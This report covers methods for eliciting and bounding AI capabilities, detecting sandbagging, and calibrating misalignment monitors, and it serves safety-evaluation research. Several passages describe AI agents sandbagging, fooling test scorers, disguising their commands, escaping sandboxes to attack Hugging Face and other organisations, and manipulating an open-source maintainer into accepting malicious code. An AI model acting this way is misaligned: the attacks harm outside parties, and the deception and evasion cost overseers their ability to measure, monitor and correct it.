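AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Its Science of Evaluations team therefore wrote a checklist for experiments that try to raise a model's performance. The checklist has three aims: scientific rigour, shared knowledge and good craftsmanship. In an experiment, the main items would come in roughly this order:

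1. Establish a baseline, so that the team can tell how much a new technique adds.
2. Choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot study.
3. Check whether the tasks used to develop the technique differ from those used to measure it, and make sure that no answers have leaked into the test.
4. Find and fix gross failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning.
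5. Report the result in a common format, even if the technique didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it.

The third step guards against overestimating a model's capabilities, and the fourth against underestimating them. OpenAI risked an overestimate when GPT-6 Astra passed an exploit task by recalling a different published flaw.

AISI also relates its results to different kinds of attacker, who vary in their skill at elicitation, in how much computing power they can afford, and in their knowledge of the subject, which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers. A score that took a team of specialists weeks to achieve may overstate what a lone amateur could do today. It may still help forecast what later models will do, since AISI thinks that what elicitation achieves now can indicate what those models will do more easily.

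A team that follows the protocol is less likely to miss an ability through carelessness. But another attempt might still score higher, so treating the team's best score as an upper bound requires further assumptions.

### What turns a score into an upper bound

Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one meant to set an upper limit on some measure of risk from a model in a particular setting. The developer chooses the measure, such as the number of hidden weaknesses the model inserts into company code each month, and estimates the limit by extrapolating from the model's best performance on a proxy task, as in an inability argument.

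The developer uses a red team in place of the people who might misuse the model, and assumes the team is at least as capable as they are. This assumption is fairly easy to check by comparing the two groups' skills and labour. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent, but they would be a poor substitute for a government's intelligence service.

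The developer also has to consider whether the model itself might perform better in use than it did in the test. The essay calls deliberate underperformance of this kind sandbagging. To rule it out, a developer can prompt a helpful-only model or retrain the model on the dangerous task. The argument for each method rests on assumptions that can fail:

| Method | What the developer must assume | How the assumption can fail |
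|---|---|---|
| Prompting a helpful-only model | The developer has thought of every way in which the model might underperform | The model imitates what a person would do, although it could do better in its own way |
| Prompting a helpful-only model | Helpful-only training has removed the causes of underperformance, or those that remain are unlikely | The model holds back on only a few important tasks, which the training did not include |
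| Retraining on the task | A model that holds back in the test also holds back during the training | With five dangerous tasks for training and five for testing, the model holds back on just one of the test tasks |
| Retraining on the task | The training penalises holding back | People cannot demonstrate, or even recognise, the best that the model can do |
| Retraining on the task | The penalty is enough to remove the behaviour | There are too few demonstrations, or the model holds back so rarely that the training barely registers it |

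Training on human demonstrations may fail to bring out a model's best performance even when the model is no more intelligent than people. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. An agent trained to copy the humans' working habits might do worse than one that used its own methods.

A developer can also look for signs that sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can come up with sandbagging strategies, whether its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and whether it fails on hard problems more often than on easy ones. These checks work best when people know what score to expect. If a model did badly at an unfamiliar task, such as deceiving a detector that reads its internal activity, nobody would know whether the score understated its ability.

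Redwood Research concludes that how well elicitation works is an empirical question. The best way to answer it is to see whether testers can recover abilities that the researchers know are hidden in a model.

### Experiments with hidden abilities

Greenblatt and colleagues did this with locked models, which perform well only if the prompt contains a password. The researchers can measure a model's full ability with the password, then try to recover that ability without it. The tasks were programming, solving mathematics problems, criticizing faulty code and answering multiple-choice questions.

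For tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, and could unlock abilities hidden behind a different password. But when the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model could not imitate them well, adding more of them did not recover the rest of the hidden performance.

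When testers had no good demonstrations but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning often recovered much of the model's hidden ability, though less reliably. The researchers therefore warn that elicitation may become unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating the task. Adversarial testers most need an upper bound in those cases.

In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic published a harder trial. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on at least one test. The other three were harmless, but some had odd behaviors meant to mislead the auditors. The auditors had 160 working hours to find the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and measuring the models' internal activity.

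The testers judged only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and suspected all three harmless models, one of which was a copy of the small model they had been given for comparison. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they judged two of the five correctly.

The auditors were much better at recovering the hidden ability than at identifying which models were hiding it. After training on one correct demonstration of the test task, the sandbagging model they had missed performed better than it did with its password. The other sandbagging model underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges, and the auditors ran out of time before they could train it on those. Later analysis showed that one demonstration would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 for the password. The training had evidently improved the model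 as well as unlocking its hidden ability.

A developer can set an upper bound without knowing which model was sandbagging, as long as it has a score at least as high as the hidden ability. Training on the task itself produced such a score in both cases, but other methods did not. Prompting was unreliable, and training the models not to refuse requests had no effect on either sandbagger. Training on different tasks helped with the model that held back broadly, but not with the one that held back selectively.

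These results may overstate how well training works, because locked models could be easier to unlock than a model that withholds ability to pursue its own goals. The tests also had clear right answers, and both sandbaggers came from the same base model, Llama 3.3. With only ten models, including those in a practice round, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often any of the methods would work.

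Further training can also fail to reveal a model's full abilities. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning did not recover the abilities of deliberately locked models. Training on examples quickly recovered them, and monitors could detect the behaviour. The failure is a particular problem for tests that rely on reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's cyber tests of gpt-oss did. A flat score after such training might mean that the model had reached its limit, or that it never tried the actions that would have earned a reward.

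### Models that recognise tests

A model has to recognise tests to hold back only during them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 could identify conventional tests when asked to sort transcripts, but that doesn't show how often a model considers, unprompted, whether it is being tested, or how much its scores change when it does.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can distort measurements of propensity (what it tends to do) more directly than measurements of capability (what it can do). For example, a model may be more honest than usual if it knows its honesty is being tested. Many hacking challenges are obviously artificial, but a model that recognizes one may still simply solve it. Recognizing the test lowers its capability score only if it also has some reason to do badly and acts on it.

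There is evidence for some of these steps. Taylor and colleagues cite research in which models behaved differently under evaluation, and other research in which models could lower their performance to resemble a weaker system's. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back in training when they had enough information about their situation. They did so more often when they picked up that information from their surroundings than when the researchers included it in the instructions. But the models showed more ability to reason about this strategy than inclination to carry it out. These findings justify checking for sandbagging, but they do not show that any particular low score came from it.

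Testers could give a model the same task with and without signs that it is a test, and compare the success rates. A lower rate when the signs are present would suggest that the original score was too low. If the rates are equal, the model may be making a full effort both times, or it may have recognised both as tests. Retraining the model on the task is useful here because it doesn't depend on deceiving the model.

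### Whether ordinary use would reveal a withheld ability

If a model holds back during tests, whether monitoring can make up for this depends on why the model holds back and what its users ask for.

If a model held back an ability only when it suspected a test, and believed its real users were real, its use after release would reveal the ability. Its logs would contain successes on tasks like those it had failed in testing. A developer could check for this by comparing the model's test scores with its success rates on similar work for customers. The comparison is most promising for skills with many legitimate uses. For example, a model that had hidden its ability to find security flaws might still find them for programmers who wanted to fix their code.

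Commercial pressure also works against broad sandbagging. Redwood Research describes a dilemma for a model hiding its research ability. Failures on only a few important tasks stand out, but if the model does badly at research in general, the company's engineers will keep training it to do better, and may remove the sandbagging without knowing it was there.

Taylor and colleagues' results with two sandbagging models give this argument some indirect support but also show its limit. The model that held back across a broad range of tasks recovered on most of them after training on a different task, but the model that held back selectively did not. A model might recover in the same way while its developer trained it for ordinary work. However, a model that withholds an ability only for a narrow kind of attack could continue to withhold it after a great deal of training on useful tasks.

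Use would reveal nothing if nobody asked for the ability, and the first person to ask may be someone who intends to misuse it.

The model might also hold back in use. If it can detect that the developer reads its logs, it has the same incentive to underperform with customers as with testers. Taylor and colleagues point out that developers could also cause sandbagging by mistake, for example with a superficial attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Such a model would underperform with both testers and customers until someone found the right prompt or retrained it. Reading the logs would probably not expose it, since the auditors in the experiment read one sandbagger's transcripts closely and found nothing suspicious.

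Real sandbagging could be easier to detect if the model wrote out its reasoning, which the experiment was not designed to capture. A developer that suspects a hidden ability can still try to reveal it before release by training the model on a few good demonstrations. Waiting for a customer to reveal it would take longer and might never work.

### Behaviour that a sample of tests can miss

Some models might behave badly only on particular inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) examines how much testers can learn about such a model from its answers alone. One example is a self-driving car tested mostly in good weather. If snow is rare in the test data, testers learn little about the risk to an owner who lives where it snows constantly.

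Suppose that one test input in a thousand triggers the behaviour, and that the model is indistinguishable from a safe one on all other inputs. The rule of three applies here too, so testers who choose inputs at random need about 3,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of triggering it at least once.

Srivastava also calculates how wrong an estimate of the risk in use must be. Let δ be the fraction of real inputs that trigger the behaviour, and L the extra harm per triggered input. If the testers run *m* randomly chosen tests and don't know whether they have the safe model or the unsafe one, then for at least one of the two, the average error of any estimate is at least

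(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^*m*

In a hypothetical case, triggers make up one test input in a thousand but one real input in ten, and every trigger causes a failure, so L is 1. After 100 tests, the estimated failure rate must be off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average for one of the models. After 3,000 tests, this minimum falls to about 0.1 points. The actual error may be larger in both cases.

This result holds for random tests and describes the worst case. Srivastava does not claim that ordinary models have such triggers. Other parts of his preprint are less reliable, and one proof still contains an abandoned calculation, but the argument about random sampling is simple and sound.

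Adversarial testers look for the inputs most likely to cause trouble, and may also inspect or retrain the model, so they can do better than random sampling whenever the trigger follows a pattern they can guess. But in the invented case, about 30 real conversations would give monitoring a 95 percent chance of encountering a trigger, though the monitor would still have to recognise the failure. Srivastava's argument therefore supports monitoring for unwanted behaviour that is rare in tests and common in use, but not for abilities that hardly anyone tries to use.

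### Underestimates and late warnings

The tests used so far may also be too easy for the next model. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) mathematically models what happens when developers keep testing AI as it becomes more dangerous. It places all dangers on a single scale and estimates a model's level as the highest that any test detects. This estimate is a lower bound because a model can't pass a test above its true level.

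How good the estimate is depends on test sensitivity, the rate at which tests detect danger at each level of the scale. If a model has crossed a threshold, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

*e*^(−S)

where S is the sensitivity added up over all levels between the threshold and the model's true level.

In a hypothetical example, a scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the tests have a sensitivity of 0.5 per level. For a model at level 10, S (the sensitivity summed over the levels from the threshold to the model's level) is 2.5, and the chance that the tests missed the crossing is about 8 percent. If nobody has built good tests for the higher levels, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 per level above level 6, S falls to 0.9 and the chance rises to about 41 percent.

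Bova and colleagues identify two ways testing can fail, the first of which is a biased estimate. With a constant test sensitivity of 0.5, the estimate settles about two levels below the true level, and with a sensitivity of 2, about half a level below. If the tests become less sensitive at the top of the scale, the gap grows as models advance. A test suite that has become too easy for models has this defect, because a perfect score shows only that the model's limit is somewhere above the hardest task.

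The other failure is late detection. If most tests lie below the threshold and few above it, the developer may assess its models accurately until they become dangerous, and then fail to notice the change. Using only very hard tests doesn't solve this, because the developer then learns little about the approach to the threshold and has less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing effort between tests near the current estimate and more severe ones.

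Monitoring could enter this calculation as another source of sensitivity, mainly at the levels of danger that users often reach.

The calculation leaves out false alarms, and real dangers cannot all be measured on one scale. Bova and colleagues also warn that tests may become less sensitive at high levels if models have an incentive to underperform. The estimates could then remain accurate for years and become inaccurate only when models were capable enough to be dangerous.

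## What testing near the limit costs and what harm it can do

Harder tests would catch abilities that easier ones miss, but they need more computing time, more expert labour and stronger containment. Testers cannot find out some things about a model's dangers, however much they spend. Testing can also cause the kind of harm it is supposed to prevent: in July 2026, AI agents under test attacked outside organisations.

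### Computing time, expert labour and access

Testing an AI system on a long task is expensive partly because testers have to repeat the task. AISI, for example, made ten attempts with each checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, too few to tell whether the rise from 3 successes to 6 was luck. It would need about 42 attempts with each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30 to 60 percent. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take 8.4 billion tokens for one comparison on one simulated network.

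Lower token limits would save money but could understate what the model can do. AISI has released a tool that instead stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. This saves the most on tasks that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails, and the least on tasks near the model's limit, where results vary most.

Falling prices do less to reduce the cost of testing near the limit than the cost of repeating older tests. In *The Price of Progress*, published in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of five to ten each year. But they found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had come from models that cost more to run. A developer can therefore repeat last year's test cheaply, but a test near the limit needs the newest model, the longest tasks and the largest budget. If tokens cost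 a fifth as much next year but tasks at the limit needed ten times as many, testing would cost twice as much.

Testing also takes many hours of human work. To establish how hard a task is, testers usually time skilled people doing it. METR collected 563 of these baselines for a suite of 189 tasks, which took more than 1,500 hours even though many of the tasks were short. Timing three people on each of fifty 20-hour tasks would take 3,000 hours. Looking for deliberate underperformance is also slow. Taylor and colleagues gave their auditors a total of 240 hours for five models.

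The release schedule can limit testing more than the budget does. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. Governments have negotiated earlier access. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave the center versions with safeguards reduced or removed. A few weeks of access is enough for automated tests, but not for a trial that has to recruit and observe people.

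### A trial with 153 novices

One such trial tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work that a biological attack might require. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes how 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The trial ran from June to August 2025. The organisers randomly assigned each participant to a group that could consult AI models or a group that had only the internet.

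In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. With so few successes, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 6 points in favour of the AI group. A 6-point advantage would mean that AI nearly doubled the success rate.

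AI users did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group. A pooled analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI being a moderate hindrance or a substantial help.

A larger trial would narrow the range. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, the organisers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had. Recruiting and supervising them would have taken longer. Even with the smaller groups, developers had moved on to newer models by the time the results appeared, so the trial couldn't establish how much help the latest models would give.

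Part of the work remains useful after the tested models are replaced. The internet group's results show what novices can do without AI, and a later trial could reuse the same tasks. Monitoring could not have supplied those results, because a developer's logs record what a user asked but not whether the experiment worked.

### Limits that money does not remove

Models can improve faster than testers can build tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more. If a model solved all five, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as low as 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The result would also be weak evidence of how the model would do on a task that takes a person a month. A developer can pay for longer tasks, but someone has to design them, check them and time people on them, and the next model may arrive before that work is done.

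Other experiments would be illegal or unethical however much a developer spent, such as asking volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen or letting a model attack a working hospital. Testers have to use proxy tasks instead, and the link between these and real harm is uncertain. A novice who finished every task in the biology trial might still not be able to carry out an attack, which needs other skills and materials. Testers also learn little from a novice's failure about how much AI would help a trained biologist.

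In cybersecurity tests, proxies for real targets often have no defenders, as in AISI's simulated network. A tester can add simulated defenders, but can't lawfully have a model attack an unsuspecting company to see how its staff respond. OpenAI's agents accidentally attacked such a company in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced the safeguards on several models to test what they could do and which safeguards they would need in deployment. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden text, or flag. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access.

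A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the incident. Signs of trouble had appeared while OpenAI was training it and related models. On 12 May an agent left a note for others in an internal software store that many agents used, and on 26 May an agent got onto the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who dealt with a breakdown of the store in early July did not know about the notes or grasp their significance. Staff closed the security gaps they knew of and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the notes. They then restarted the tests.

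By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used more than a thousand transcripts to reconstruct what happened next. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. On 10 July one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that somebody had left exposed online. By the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents had joined an attack on the company.

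They were mostly trying to learn how to fool the test's scoring software. Many had tasks they could not solve, and had already worked out how to produce the right flag without solving them. But they had read in ExploitGym's published documentation that the scorer also checks how a model obtained the flag. They sought records on Hugging Face that might show how to get past this check. OpenAI's own version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

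The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face shut the intruders out after two days and reported the break-in to the police without knowing who was behind it. It announced the intrusion on 16 July.

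Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's staff finally found them after a security alert on 19 July, and the next day the company connected their activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. It deactivated the prototype, encrypted the prototype's files and barred OpenAI researchers from using it.

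OpenAI did not run its monitors of written reasoning on these tests, although it later found that its improved system would have raised an alert before the break-in. The agents also falsified the test's records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had disguised some of the commands it ran as different ones. The falsification was small in scale and, judging by their reasoning, the agents meant to deceive the scorer rather than people.

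OpenAI paid for the roughly $400,000 worth of tokens used to analyse the transcripts. The investigators had six days on its premises, looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July, and allowed the company to redact non-public information. They said they had noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI had responded.

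### Accidents at other organisations

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests going back to April. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes the cause as a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. The test machines were connected to the live internet, but the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. In one case, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems.

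AISI had its own accident between 25 and 28 July, while testing agents on two cyber challenges with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most elaborate case, described in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Mythos 5 invented online identities and pressed a volunteer who maintained open-source software to approve malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

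The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. AISI discovered the problem within days because general monitoring of its network detected unusual traffic. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that the institute could not tell whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. They may have mistaken the internet for part of the exercise, or they may have knowingly ignored the limits of their task, but the danger to the people affected is the same.

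Meta and Google have disclosed incidents too. A TechRadar writer estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published accounts of roughly 30 incidents between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, and suspects that the true total is over 80. Google took about four months to confirm a breach that its Gemini model committed in May. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, Meta came forward after OpenAI did. ITPro has also linked incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations at Irregular, the company that assessed GPT-6 Astra. Developers that rely on the same tester may therefore share a weakness.

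These counts cannot give an accident rate for near-limit testing because they mix training with evaluation, nobody has published the total number of runs, and developers began searching their records only after July. AISI's figure of 8 percent of runs comes from two challenges under unusually permissive conditions.

### What testers changed

Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments. OpenAI began moving untrusted work into more isolated sandboxes with less internet access. It now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also training models to stop or report the problem when a task is broken or impossible, instead of looking for a way round it. AISI published an account of its security changes on 1 October and said that work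 remained.

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order requires of federal agencies. It groups the practices by stage:

| Stage | Practices |
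|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of staff and organisation |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; testing and securing the monitors |
| Respond | Keeping and analysing evidence; shutting down the activity |
| Recover | Checking and strengthening containment before agents restart |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying the government; informing the public |

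The agencies advise testers to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. They recommend giving agents only the access a task needs, discarding infrastructure after one use, and allowing only approved network connections. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should plant decoys to reveal an agent that has left its permitted area, and have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails.

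Several of these practices address mistakes OpenAI made. The agencies define a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction from its operator or an attacker, and that compromises the operator's limits. They define a near-miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and ask organisations to set criteria for both in advance. Under such criteria, the notes and internet access in May should have triggered a review. The recovery practice would have required OpenAI to check its containment before restarting the tests on 8 July.

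The practices are not binding, however, and mainly address organisations that train or test AI. TechRadar's author objects that none of the outside victims was doing either. The definition also excludes actions an attacker provoked by planting instructions, although these can do the same damage. State laws did not fill the gap. Transformer quoted an assessment that the Hugging Face attack seemingly would not have been reportable under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. The Decoder reported that METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings.

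### Whether the accidents argue for less testing

One reading of these events is that developers should do less near-limit testing, because the tests created the danger. OpenAI's agents had reduced safeguards, a very large allowance for reasoning, and tasks they could not solve. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. Ordinary users would probably have seen this behaviour far less often. On this reading, a company that tests for rare disasters under such conditions may cause more harm than it prevents.

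But the escapes began before the test, when agents found ways to communicate and reach the internet during training in May. A developer that cancelled its capability tests but kept training would still have faced much of the hazard, and would have lost one of its chances to discover it.

Testing arguably revealed dangerous abilities before any customer could use them. The agents found and used previously unknown flaws in real systems, and together achieved what single agents probably could not have. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable ability soon, so defenders gained a warning. But no release decision depended on the prototype, and OpenAI learned of the danger only after its agents had attacked another company. A test designed to look for this behaviour in a sealed copy of a network could have provided much of the same information without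 an attack on a real company. AISI did similar testing in September and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The evidence therefore favours safer test sites over fewer tests. Testers have to remove a model's refusals to learn what a criminal could get from it, but for most tasks they do not have to give it a way out of the sandbox. The exceptions are tasks that depend on the live internet. A simulated internet lacks the variety of the real one, and a model may recognise it as artificial, so isolated tests can underestimate what the model can do. Testers have to decide in each case whether the extra information from live access is worth the risk to outsiders, who have no say in the decision.

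Choosing tasks involves a similar compromise. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Testers can't drop the tasks that models fail, since those show where a model's limit lies. But they can check that a solution exists and let the model report that it is stuck without penalty. For tasks with no known solution, they can run fewer agents and watch them more closely.

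These risks are a reason to monitor the tests rather than replace them with monitoring of customers. But better containment and closer supervision will make each test near the limit more expensive. A developer with a fixed budget will have to run fewer of them, so it needs a sound way to decide which models and updates require one.

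## What a monitor needs before an absence of alerts counts as evidence

A developer that can run only a few tests near the limit will rely more on its monitors, even when they raise no alert. A day without alerts may mean that nothing harmful happened or that the monitor missed something harmful. To judge which is more likely, the developer needs to know how often the monitor catches harmful cases and how often it flags harmless ones. A monitor is calibrated if someone has measured both rates on cases like those it is supposed to catch.

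### Rare harms and many false alarms

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is how often harmful cases occur in the traffic. Together these determine precision, the share of flagged cases that really are harmful:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

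A hypothetical service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor flags 90 percent of the harmful conversations and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, and a second monitor with the same rates checks everything the first one flags.

| | Harmful cases flagged per day | Harmless cases flagged per day | Precision | Harmful cases missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% | 1 |
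| After the second stage | about 8 | about 10 | 45% | about 2 |

Few developers could have staff read 10,000 alarms a day to find nine real cases, but a small team could read 18. The second row assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently. But a long conversation between two malware researchers might falsely trigger both stages, so more than 10 false alarms would probably remain.

A day without alerts is stronger evidence that no harm occurred when the monitor has higher recall, meaning it flags a larger share of harmful cases. If three harmful cases occurred, a monitor with 90 percent recall would miss all three 0.1 percent of the time, while one with 30 percent recall would miss all three 34 percent of the time. These figures assume that missing one case doesn't make the monitor more likely to miss another. If one attacker used the same trick three times, the monitor might well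 miss every attempt.

Measuring a monitor's recall requires a set of cases already known to be harmful. If the monitor catches 29 out of 29, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its recall on such cases is above 90 percent. To be equally confident that recall is above 99 percent, the developer would need the monitor to catch 299 out of 299.

### Checking the traffic that the monitor passed

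A developer can also look for misses directly by auditing a random sample of unflagged conversations. In the example, one harmful case a day gets past the first stage. A random 5 percent sample of the unflagged traffic would include such a case about once every 20 days, and the auditor would still have to recognise it.

Such an audit is slow and expensive. The auditor would have to read about 500,000 conversations a day, and about 10 million for each miss found. If the auditor also wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless conversations, each real miss would come with about 10,000 false alarms. Sixty days without finding a miss would rule out a rate of one miss a day with 95 percent confidence, but the developer might have replaced the model by then.

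Alarms that the second stage dismissed are a better place to look for its mistakes. About one in 11,000 is a harmful case, compared with one in 10 million in the unflagged traffic, so an auditor could review all of them and find a miss almost every day. But this wouldn't reveal anything about cases that the first stage never flagged.

Targeted sampling can also reduce the work. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. This should find more problems per conversation read, but it favours cases that resemble known problems. Developers still need the random sample to estimate how much the monitor misses, unless they know how likely each conversation was to be chosen.

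### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, gives a fuller account of the company's monitoring system. NDTV Profit and the Spanish-language technology outlet Diario TI (2026) explain its four layers:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. It also sends a random 5 percent of the traffic they don't flag to the next layer, because it is still evaluating whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.
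- Layer 1 is a model that reviews an agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the whole history of the case and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents that need a response, and another for behaviour worth studying.
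- Layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person. OpenAI uses it for sensitive work such as training, evaluations and internal use of its coding tool, Codex.

Human responders then examine the affected systems and contain the incident. Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the Layer 1 reviewer.

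Layer 3 uses different evidence from the earlier layers, so it is less likely to repeat their mistakes. During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents disguised the commands they had run. A reviewer that sees only the transcript could miss this, while network logs might expose it.

The probes make it affordable to check a large volume of traffic. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, reports that probes can resist jailbreaks well enough for real products and cost orders of magnitude less than classifiers built on language models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use systems that start with probes. If a probe cost a thousandth as much as a reviewing model and flagged 1 percent of traffic for review, and the model also reviewed a random 5 percent, the system would cost about 6 percent as much as having the model review everything. The random sample would account for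 about four fifths of that cost, so a developer might be tempted to drop it, but would then be unable to see what the probes missed.

False alarms also limit how people can respond. Diario TI reports that OpenAI pages staff at any hour only for alerts from frontier training. It pages them during working hours for other traffic, and has turned paging off for internal Codex use.

The customer version of OpenAI's monitor does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's human reviewers. It can pause a conversation and ask the user to check what the agent did. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, says that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work. If OpenAI's staff rarely check these flags, the company will find it harder to measure what share of them are correct.

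### A thousand alerts and none at the highest level

OpenAI's earlier monitor for its employees' coding agents shows how hard it is to interpret a low number of alerts. When OpenAI reported on it in March 2026, the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the agents. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

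The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, along with others they had not. This partly measures recall, because the employees found their cases without the monitor's help, but it covers only misconduct that employees notice. An agent that hid its sabotage well might escape both the employees and the monitor. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet say with confidence how often the monitor missed misconduct in real traffic.

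OpenAI also tested the monitor on agents that tried to slip sabotage into the company's code. The monitor performed perfectly, but the company considered the test unrealistically straightforward in many ways. The absence of top-level alerts is therefore good evidence that blatant scheming was rare or absent in these sessions, but much weaker evidence about concealed scheming.

### Measuring recall for each kind of harm

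A developer has to measure its monitor's recall separately for each kind of harm, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose a developer tests its monitor on 90 scams and 10 network attacks, and the monitor catches every scam and none of the attacks. Its overall recall is 90 percent, but an absence of alerts would be worthless as evidence about network attacks. Showing that recall is above 90 percent for one kind of harm takes at least 29 cases, all of which the monitor must catch, so covering 20 kinds would take at least 580.

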